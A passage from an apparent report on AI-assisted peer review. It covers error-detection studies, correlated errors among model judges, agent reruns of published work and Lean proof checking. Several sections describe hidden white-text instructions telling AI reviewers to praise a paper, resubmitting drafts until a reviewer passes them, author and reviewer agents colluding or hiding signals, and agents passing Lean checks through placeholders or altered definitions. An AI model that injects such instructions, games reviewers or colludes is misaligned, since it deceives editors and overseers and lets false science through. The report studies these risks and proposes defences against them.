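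The more important limit is that the human reviewers were asked to help authors improve their drafts, not to focus on whether a journal should publish them, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the revised papers were better. Editors can also prefer a review that misses the most important error, and the experiment does not measure how often that happens.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington mention a 2026 study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another 2026 study, two editors at a cardiology journal read reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written them, and rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

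### How many errors AI reviewers find

Planting errors in papers tests reviewers more directly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting important information. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test with 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The table gives some results from both studies.

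| Papers | AI reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | GPT-5.5, high reasoning setting (run in June 2026) | 71% |
| Psychology | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (March 2026) | 60% |
| Psychology | Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking (June 2026) | 52% |
| Psychology | Gemini 3.1 Pro (March 2026) | 42% |
| Astrophysics | Skepthical, a specialised reviewing system | 71% |
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5 in a structured set-up | 61% |
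| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 in a structured set-up | 81% |
| Machine learning | Two open-weight reviewers tuned for the field | under 3% |

The better AI systems find a much larger share of errors than the quarter to a third that human reviewers found in the medical trials. The papers and errors were different, and no humans took the newer tests, so these results don't establish that the systems are two or three times as good. Still, the gap is large, and a GPT-5.5 review in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents.

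AI reviewers also varied widely in how many errors they found. On machine-learning papers, one found four-fifths of the errors, while two others, which their makers had tuned for that field, found almost none. Readers therefore learn very little from a journal's announcement that it uses "AI review". Claude Opus 4.8, whose reviews did well in King and Worthington's comparison, missed nearly half of the errors in Litvak's study. The settings were not identical, but the contrast is a good reason to test error detection separately from how helpful a review seems.

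AI reviewers also raise many points. With no extra reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 70 per paper, and found 66 of the planted errors. Litvak did not check whether the other comments identified real faults in the original papers or were false alarms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for humans. The GPT reviews covered more of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, but most of that advantage disappeared after an adjustment for length. A reviewer who lists everything scores better on planted-error tests than one who stops after finding fatal flaws, as the *BMJ* reviewer did after three. Someone has to read the whole list, and AI reviewers ask for extra experiments more often than humans do, so a false alarm can waste weeks of an author's time.

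Seven of the psychology errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader might have asked whether there were other measures, but no AI review included that question. Waks and Glocker's judges had the same trouble with missing information, which is another reason to give reviewers a list of what a paper should contain.

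All of the models in the table are older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Current reviewers may therefore do better, but it isn't safe to assume so without a test. Claude Opus 4.8 found slightly fewer errors than the earlier Opus 4.6, which found 59, although a gap that small could be chance.

### Scores, favouritism and hidden instructions

Editors often want a score as well as a list of problems, and AI scores depend heavily on the model and the prompt. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared five models' scores with the official human scores for 120 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With an ordinary prompt, all five models gave higher scores than the humans, by 0.4 to 2.9 points on average. With a strict prompt, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 became harsher than the humans, and only a Gemini 3.5 model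 remained much too generous.

The strict prompt lowered Gemini's average score from 7.7 to 6.5, but its ranking of the papers matched the human ranking about as well as before (a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.45). A journal can correct general leniency by raising its acceptance threshold, but that doesn't fix a poor ranking. However, the average scores of the two human committees at NeurIPS had a correlation of only about 0.55 to 0.59, so by this rough comparison the model was not far behind.

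AI reviewers also disagree with each other. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference at which AI systems were both authors and reviewers, three AI reviewers scored 315 papers. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?*, a January 2026 analysis of the conference's data, gives their average scores as 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2. On 49% of the papers, the scores differed by at least three points. If an organiser had used only one of these reviewers, the choice of reviewer would have determined whether many papers were accepted.

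Letting human reviewers use AI seems to matter less. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that the organisers of ICML, also a machine-learning conference, ran in 2026. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, papers received nearly the same scores and decisions whether or not their reviewers were allowed to use language models. This is reassuring about bias, but similar scores do not show that either group of reviewers found the errors.

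Favouritism is a more serious problem when the author is an AI agent. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that models rate their own output more favourably, and King and Worthington cite a 2025 study in which models also preferred text by other AI models. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. Style therefore does not explain their result, but they tested reviews, not papers. An editor who wants to know whether a model favours AI-written papers would need to run the same test on papers, keeping the scientific content constant.

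A sensible minimum is to choose an AI reviewer from a different developer than the model the author used, so the journal needs a record of that model. Developers' own papers need the same separation. If a journal used an OpenAI model to review OpenAI's account of its safety tests, the review would not be independent, because OpenAI would have trained the reviewer.

Authors can also attack an AI reviewer directly by putting an instruction to praise the paper in white type on a white page. A human reader won't see it, but the reviewing model may read it along with the rest of the text. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that such hidden text has manipulated models, but stress that these measurements are dated and need repeating on each new model. An editor can reduce the risk by removing text that isn't visible on the page, and can plant harmless hidden instructions in test papers to see whether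 the score changes.

A subtler attack needs no hidden text. Suppose an AI reviewer has a 10% chance of passing a given flawed paper, and that small changes in wording are enough to give it a fresh chance. An agent that can privately consult the same reviewer on 20 versions will find at least one that passes with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The agent then submits that version. King and Worthington suggest an arrangement that would make this harder. Authors would run their paper through a journal's public review prompt and submit the review with their replies, which helps honest authors fix mistakes early. The editor would also run a second AI review with a private prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases.

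### Deciding whether an AI reviewer may replace a human one

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose treating agent review like quality control in a factory that makes too many items to inspect one by one. Experts would check a random sample of the claims the agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. This is a workable procedure when combined with planted errors.

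1. Choose a narrow task that has a right answer, such as whether the reported analysis supports the main claim. UC Davis's *Fighting Fire with Fire* likewise recommends that journals limit AI reviews to tasks they can validate.
2. Plant errors in recent papers from the field, including deletions and hidden instructions, and mix in some clean papers. Give the same papers to human reviewers and to the AI reviewer, and count both missed errors and false alarms.
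3. Run the AI reviewer alongside the existing process for a while, without letting it decide anything. Have experts check a random sample of the claims it accepts, and a smaller sample of those it rejects.
4. Publish the results with the exact model version, the prompt and the dates. Hand the task over only if the AI reviewer does at least as well as the human ones, and name a person who remains responsible for the decisions.
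5. Repeat the tests with new papers whenever the model or the prompt changes, and give the task back to people if the results get worse.

The papers in steps 2 and 5 have to be new because models may train on any published test. Litvak released the psychology papers and errors knowing that this would spoil them as a test, reasoning that another set is easy to make.

Planted errors measure the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, while the sample measures how many mistakes remain in accepted work, which also depends on how many there were to begin with. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of serious errors and raises no false alarms. If the share of incoming claims with a serious error rises from 5% to 20%, the share among accepted claims rises from about 1.6% to about 7%, even though the reviewer is as good as before. A journal should therefore also repeat the sampling when its submissions change,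 for example when a new group of agents starts sending in papers.

### How much a sample can establish

Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen claims that an AI reviewer has accepted, and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the experts may have been lucky. If the rate were $p$, the chance of drawing 300 sound claims in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

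$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%.$$

A journal that checks 300 claims and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about $3/n$ for any reasonably large sample of $n$ claims with no errors. Checking 30 claims and finding no errors only shows that the rate is below about 10%.

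If the experts find 3 serious errors in the 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the upper limit, at the same level of confidence, rises to about 2.6%. If the AI reviewer has accepted 10,000 claims, roughly 100 are probably wrong, and as many as 260 could be. The experts would have needed to check about 775 claims, and find only 3 errors, to be confident that the rate was below 1%.

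Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how people will use the claims and how well human reviewers do on the same test. That rate might be excellent for incremental results in optimisation theory and unacceptable for drug doses. Gusev and Bernal Neira want each field to set its own standard and to demand more evidence where a failure would be damaging or hard to reverse.

The journal has to set the sample size in advance. If the experts find an error at claim 290 and keep going until the rate looks better, the 95% figure no longer holds. Sequential sampling plans avoid this problem by setting the rules for when to stop beforehand, and they can save work when the result is clear early. The sample also has to be random. Experts who choose the claims that interest them may miss the dull ones where mistakes are concentrated.

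All of this assumes that the experts recognise an error when they see one, and the human trials give little reason to assume so. Let $d$ be the share of serious errors that the experts detect. When they find nothing wrong in 300 claims, the limit of 1% applies only to errors they would have detected, so the limit on the true rate is

$$p < \frac{1\%}{d}.$$

If the experts, like the *BMJ* reviewers, find about a third of the errors, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The journal can estimate $d$ by planting errors in some of the claims in the experts' sample without telling them which ones.

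Even this correction works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how errors in actual papers are distributed. Experts and AI reviewers may also miss the same kinds of error, especially if both have only the paper. For a type of error that neither can detect, $d$ is zero, and the experts could check thousands of accepted claims without finding one. They are more likely to find such errors if they also get the data, the code and the full record, and enough time to use them.

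## Making sure reviewers do not share the same errors

Editors ask for several reviews because they hope one reviewer will notice what another missed. But if two reviewers overlook exactly the same errors, the second reviewer finds no additional errors, and their agreement makes the paper look more reliable than it is.

### From Condorcet to the effective number of reviewers

The classic argument for panels is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a panel vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right more often than not, and they err independently. A majority vote then becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching certainty. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time on a panel of three and about 90% on a panel of nine.

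Reviewers' errors are independent if knowing that one reviewer made a mistake doesn't change how likely it is that another did. Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make errors that aren't independent, because they had the same training or because the paper has a flaw that almost anyone would overlook.

A formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965, in a book on survey sampling, shows how much a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated. For $k$ reviewers, the effective number is

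$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two reviewers. To calculate it, you mark each reviewer's answer to each question as right (0) or wrong (1), correlate every pair of reviewers and take the mean. If $\varphi$ is 0, nine reviewers count as nine. If it is 1, they count as one. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches $1/\varphi$, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand reviewers are worth no more than 2.5 independent ones.

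### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read two short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Since 100 people had labelled every item, Kohli took the most common human label as the right answer. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, which gives

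$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

effective votes, with a ceiling of about 2.6 for a panel of any size. Five judges were already worth 1.96 on average. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

If the nine models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). On the other two datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

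Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more reliable judges, but no method that consistently improved accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

Some of these items have no clear answer, so a model could count as wrong for choosing a reading that many people shared. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

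Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same datasets, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing from the pooled human labels, which also defined the right answers, so the comparison may favor people. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and judging a pair of sentences is a much smaller task than reviewing a paper, so the figure of two votes is a reason for caution about panels in general but not an estimate for today's AI reviewers.

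### Other panels and other models

A larger panel at Amazon had almost the same effective size. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from different developers to check whether attributes such as colour matched a product's description. They gave each model three different prompts, which made 21 judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Panels of three judges were 91.8% accurate when they used three families, compared with 89.9% when they used one family with three prompts.

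Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat its best member, by 95% to 92%. The comparison is slightly circular, because the researchers accepted most of the reference labels without human review when the panel agreed with them. Still, two panels with similar effective numbers can differ in whether they beat their best member, so an organiser has to test that separately.

The problem extends beyond these two sets of judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models had more similar errors than weak ones, even when they came from different developers.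 If that continues, using models from different developers will help less as models improve.

Voting can also discard correct answers that only a minority of a panel gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Peer review can avoid this loss because an editor can check a specific criticism even if only one reviewer raised it. It therefore makes more sense to collect and verify every reviewer's findings than to count how many reviewers agree, although this still misses errors that no reviewer mentions.

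### Errors that every reviewer misses

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the errors in a paper. If three reviewers err independently, the share that all three miss is

$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%.$$

Now suppose that 15% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the evidence is missing from the paper. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, so each must miss $0.15/0.85 \approx 17.6\%$ of the visible errors. Even if the reviewers are independent on those, the share that all three miss is

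$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.176^3 \approx 15.5\%.$$

That is almost six times as many, although each reviewer is exactly as good as before. Adding reviewers soon stops helping:

| Reviewers | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, 15% invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 15.0% |

The correlation between any two reviewers in the second case is about 0.41, close to Kohli's figure. But with the same miss rates and pairwise correlations, the share of errors that all three reviewers miss could be anywhere from 5.3% to 17.6%. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, no statistic based on pairs can determine how often they all fail together.

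Chen therefore measured joint failure directly, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. For hard programming problems, tested on a smaller panel, the figure was 7.9%. These percentages are rough because they rest on only 17 and 5 jointly failed problems. Chen's comparison of the same 79 science questions in two formats is more useful for peer review. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on 10 questions. Reviewing a paper is closer to writing an answer than choosing one, because reviewers are not given a list of possible errors.

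Tests with planted errors show the same pattern. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into papers from eight fields and ran one reviewing system with six different models. The best model caught 71.6% of the errors, and the six together caught 83.3%. If the models had erred independently at their measured rates, all six would have missed only about 0.7% of the errors, but they missed 16.7%, so the 15% in the worked example looks realistic. Some of the misses may come from faulty planted errors or faulty scoring rather than blind spots.

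Litvak's psychology test left a smaller remainder, the seven deletions that no system noticed. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

### Choosing a second AI reviewer

Using a model from another developer is the most common remedy, and it helps less than people tend to expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for two reviewers. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of errors, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share both miss is

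$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term depends only on how good the reviewers are. In tests on 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

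By this formula, 16.6% of errors get past two reviewers who each miss 30% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.36. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one reviewer with one who misses 20% lowers it to 12.6%. A weak model from another developer is therefore a poor second reviewer, even if its errors are less correlated with the first reviewer's.

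Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a reviewer from a different developer catches more errors. The test used 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The same Claude model that wrote them reviewed each one in a fresh session. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than one from a different developer. A lightweight model from outside did no better than Claude.

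The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because most of its reviews in the main comparison were in English, while the scoring program looked for Korean keywords. Song could not check the records of those reviews against the original output either.

The evidence is better for not using the author's own model as a reviewer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The researchers had hidden which model wrote each answer, so anonymous submission does not solve the problem.

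A sensible way to choose a second reviewer is by what it adds to the first reviewer's findings. In Litvak's test, the commercial tool Refine.ink found 57 errors, fewer than several general-purpose models, but it added more to the best model's findings than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model. Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm an undetected error could cause.

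### Changing what reviewers can see and do

Reviewers should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see the earlier conclusions and just confirmed them. One pilot is weak evidence, but this precaution takes almost no effort. It stops reviewers from influencing each other, but they can still make the same mistakes when they answer separately, as Kohli's judges did.

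Reviewers who use different methods can catch errors that a second reading would miss. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that even a checker built on the same model as the author can help, because it can concentrate on one claim, look up the source or redo the calculation, and follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. The reviewers' information or tools have to differ, since rewording the prompt did almost nothing for Kohli's panel.

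Mechanical checks are the strongest remedy for the errors they cover, including omissions like those in Waks and Glocker's study packages. Such a check might confirm that every planned run appears in the results, or that every cited paper exists. In the worked example, a fourth ordinary reviewer would reduce the share of errors that everyone misses from 15.5% to 15.1%, while a mechanical check that caught two-thirds of the invisible errors would reduce it to about 5.5%.

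A checking program finds only the errors someone thought to specify, and it can itself contain mistakes, as the bounds checker in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment did. Someone other than the author should write the program, or at least test it on known errors.

Human reviewers probably offer the perspective most different from an AI reviewer's. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, one AI reviewer covered only 26.9% of the points that human reviewers had raised. Some of the points it didn't cover may have been matters of taste, so the AI did not necessarily miss 73% of the real errors. Human reviewers lose much of their independence if they ask a chatbot for its opinion first. An editor who wants a separate human judgement should ask for the reviewer's list of problems before any AI review is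 available.

Human reviewers are expensive, so it makes sense to use them where the other checks fail. An editor can find out where that happens by planting errors, recording which reviewers catch each one, and examining the errors that everyone misses. The number of these errors matters more than the effective number of reviewers, but a small test gives only a rough estimate of it. Litvak's test had seven misses out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

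Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. You ask two reviewers separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look consistent. Consistent answers therefore don't show that the reviewers are independent.

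Reviewers face the same problem when they judge whether an AI system is dangerous, because several reassuring tests may all depend on one mistaken assumption.

### When author and reviewer agents cooperate

Besides making honest mistakes, a reviewer agent could coordinate with an author agent to pass bad work. This might happen because one operator runs both and rewards them for accepted papers, or because agents that review each other repeatedly learn to trade approvals. Coordination can be hard to distinguish from shared errors, since two agents with similar training may approve the same bad paper without communicating.

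*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against cartels and corrupt officials into five groups and suggests how each might work for AI agents. Most of these suggestions are untested, and none comes from an experiment on peer review, but they can be adapted to it fairly easily.

| Type of measure | How it could work in review | Main weakness |
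|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Suspend agents that pass bad work together, or restrict their tools | An operator can replace a suspended agent with a slightly altered copy |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Spare the first agent that reports the arrangement and hands over its logs | Agents may file false reports to earn the reward |
| Monitoring and auditing | Log messages and shared memory, and audit some reviews at random | Agents can hide signals in ordinary text |
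| Design of the exchange | Use sealed, one-time verdicts, limit private messages, and mix models | Authors and reviewers lose a chance to clear up misunderstandings |
| Governance | Keep the author's operator from choosing the reviewer or setting the pass mark, and rotate reviewers | People cannot watch every exchange when there are millions |

Separating the operators seems the best place to start, because it removes an obvious motive and does not require anyone to work out an agent's intentions. Whistleblowing is less promising because it relies on participants knowing that they are conspiring, as human conspirators do. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents may learn to coordinate without any internal representation of doing so, in which case they could not report it.

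A written rule against collusion is unlikely to be enough. In a simulated market, enforced penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026, *Institutional AI*).

An auditor who suspects coordination can rerun the interaction with the communication altered or partly removed, as Idowu and colleagues suggest. For peer review, the auditor could give the reviewer agent the same flawed paper several times, with and without the author agent's messages and any memory the two share. If the reviewer approves the paper much more often when it has the messages, they are affecting its verdict, and the auditor would have to read them to find out whether they contain a legitimate explanation. If the approval rate stays the same, the two agents may share a blind spot, and the editor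 needs a different kind of reviewer.

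## Replication, reruns and machine-checked proofs

Reviewers can all miss the same error in a paper, particularly if the paper leaves out the evidence of it. Someone who repeats the work depends much less on what the authors chose to write down.

How much researchers can learn from repeating a study depends on what they change. A rerun uses the original data and code, so it repeats any flaws in the method, whereas a replication changes the data or the program. For a mathematical claim, a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

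| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The reported numbers follow from the data and code | The data, the method, or a result that came from luck |
| Replication | The result does not depend on one dataset or one program | Any assumption that both studies share |
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement may differ from the claim in the paper |

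### How often human results hold up

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempt to repeat 100 published studies with new participants. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that only 36% of the results replicated. A similar project in experimental economics repeated 18 laboratory experiments, and 61% replicated.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The second study may have missed a real effect by chance, or the effect may depend on who takes part. But if every original finding were true and each replication had a 90% chance of detecting it, about 90% would succeed, so chance is unlikely to explain a success rate of 36%.

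Reruns ought to succeed far more often than replications, because only the person running the analysis changes. In a 2018 study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, a team picked 204 *Science* papers at random, asked the authors for their materials, and reproduced the published results for only 26% of the papers. This figure reflects record-keeping and cooperation as well as correctness, since nobody can rerun an analysis without the materials. In another study, one researcher tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. The two studies covered different fields and defined success differently, but the contrast suggests that a clear description can be more useful than a promise to share code.

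### Why replication is rare, and how it deters

A laboratory that repeats someone else's experiment pays roughly what the original cost. If the result holds up, the laboratory can publish only a confirmation of what people already believed, and if it doesn't, the laboratory has a dispute with the original authors. Journals and hiring committees mostly reward new findings, so few scientists choose to do replications.

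Even occasional replication deters some misconduct, because researchers don't know which of their results others will try to build on. Cheating doesn't pay when the chance of exposure, $p$, times the penalty exceeds the gain. Replication contributes to $p$ as follows:

$$p = r \times d,$$

where $r$ is the share of results that someone repeats and $d$ is the chance that a repeat exposes a false one. Suppose colleagues repeat one result in a hundred and expose half of the false ones. Then $p$ is 0.5%, and the penalty has to be more than 200 times the gain. If they repeat every result and are no better at spotting false ones, a penalty just over twice the gain is enough. Famous claims attract more repeats than obscure ones, so the deterrent is weakest for the minor results that make up most of the literature.

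Agents could greatly raise $r$, at least for work done on a computer. But rerunning a correct analysis doesn't reveal that the data was invented, so for that kind of fraud $d$ stays close to zero however many papers an agent reruns.

### Rerunning published work with agents

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun published research in computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, the agent has to install the software, run the authors' code and answer questions about the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best score in 2024 was 21%.

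In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the benchmark team's own software and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team then checked the remaining failures by hand. They found that the automatic grader had misgraded eight tasks and that another task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The corrected score was 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the cost of the whole run as $87, or about $2 a paper.

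The 95% score applies to papers that the benchmark's makers had already managed to rerun. They also left out code that took longer than 45 minutes to run, and asked about only some of each paper's results. The score shows that agents can rerun analyses when the materials are in order, but it is little evidence of how many papers' materials are. For ordinary analyses, the main obstacle now is getting the data and code. A journal that requires authors to deposit both could have an agent rerun every small analysis before publication for a few dollars.

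Rebuilding a calculation from a paper's text is harder than running the authors' code. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the text of 111 papers that had used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Each agent had two to four hours to read a paper, choose calculations it could finish, run them from scratch and compare the results. The agents came within 5% of the published value on 75.8% of 571 numerical claims, and the median difference was 0.9%.

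Huang had not asked for criticism, but the agents raised substantive concerns about 47 of the papers, or 42%. They found 85 of their 88 concerns only after running calculations. One paper gave an energy difference in a single layer of tungsten disulphide as 571 millielectronvolts. An agent calculated 429, closer to the 400 to 410 measured experimentally. The agent's result for a related material matched the paper's to within 2%, which suggested that the agent's method was sound.

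The agents chose which claims were feasible to reproduce, so the 75.8% figure doesn't cover everything in the papers. Only six papers earned the top grade, for an exact match. Some of the concerns may also be mistaken. In PRBench, a stricter test, agents had to reproduce whole physics papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that none of the agents tested succeeded, though the models were older than today's best.

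Huang also had agents study one paper in depth. The paper claimed that transistors made from two new materials would meet industry targets at very small sizes, but its calculations set the electrical resistance of the contacts to zero. An agent worked out that the smallest devices, at 5 nanometres, would miss the targets with any realistic resistance. The journal's reviewers had raised 21 concerns, but not this one. This was a single, carefully chosen paper, and a person had to repair some of the old software first. The result is still good evidence that running the calculations can expose problems that experts miss when they read.

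All of these repeats are computational. Huang's agents used the same physical theory and much of the same software as the original authors, so an error in either could go undetected. The experimental value for tungsten disulphide settled the disagreement because it didn't depend on the calculation.

### Bounties and escrow

Repeating a laboratory experiment costs much more than $2. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as ideas become almost free to generate, physical testing becomes the bottleneck. Computers can already propose millions of new crystal structures, which someone then has to make and measure. In medicine, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Tomašev and colleagues accept using simulations to filter ideas but not to replace experiments, partly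 because agents are good at exploiting a simulation's flaws to get a high score.

One proposal is for markets in which people and agents trade, negotiate and share out scarce resources. Replication bounties and verification escrow are two ways to pay for checking in such a market. A replication bounty is money that a funder or user offers to whoever tests a particular claim. With verification escrow, a third party holds the payment until someone independent has checked the result.

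A bounty needs careful rules. If it pays only when a claim fails, an agent can run a study several times and report the failure. Suppose the effect is real and each attempt has a 10% chance of missing it. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

A bounty that pays only for successes creates the opposite temptation, to report success. The funder should therefore approve the plan in advance and pay for a properly completed test whatever the result, much as journals agree to publish registered reports before the results are known. Including some claims already known to be false would show whether the replicators are running the tests.

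An agent has nothing to lose, but with escrow its operator loses the payment if the result fails. If the payment is $1,000 and faking the result would save $100 in computing, the operator earns more on average by being honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 10%. Escrow is weak if the operator can choose the checker, or if the fault would take years to show up. So far it is only a proposal for research agents, so nobody knows how well it would work in practice.

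### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has the strongest check. In Lean, the author writes a proof as computer code, and a small program that people can inspect confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The check is the same whether the author is a professor or an unreliable agent. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that in November 2026 such a check accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, before any human had written it out.

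The same paper describes how its author found a gap in their own work using Lean. The author had submitted a sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers, and a reviewer thought it very unlikely to be correct. When the author rebuilt the argument in Lean, they could not complete one step and found that the manuscript contained no proof of it. The reviewer was right to doubt the argument as a whole, and rebuilding it in Lean identified the unproved step.

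People and agents can still get a worthless proof past Lean. The crudest method is a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they used such placeholders. These are easy to catch because Lean can list everything a proof assumes. A shortcut in a definition is harder to find because it changes the meaning of the statement and doesn't appear in that list. In 2026, one group of research agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks with this kind of shortcut.

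### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A whole number is perfect if the divisors smaller than itself add up to it. For example, 6 is perfect because 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6. Suppose a paper claims to prove that no odd number is perfect, a question mathematicians have tried to settle for centuries.

An agent translates this into Lean. It writes $\sigma(n)$ for the sum of all the divisors of $n$, and defines a perfect number by

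$$\sigma(n) = n.$$

The definition looks reasonable, but $\sigma(n)$ includes $n$ itself. The correct condition is $\sigma(n) = 2n$. With the wrong one, the theorem takes only a line or two to prove. Every number above 1 has at least the divisors 1 and $n$, so

$$\sigma(n) \geq n + 1 > n,$$

and no number above 1 is perfect, whether odd or even. Lean accepts the proof, and rightly, because the proof is valid. There are no placeholders and no suspicious assumptions. A reader who sees only the theorem's name and Lean's approval would think the agent had solved a very old problem.

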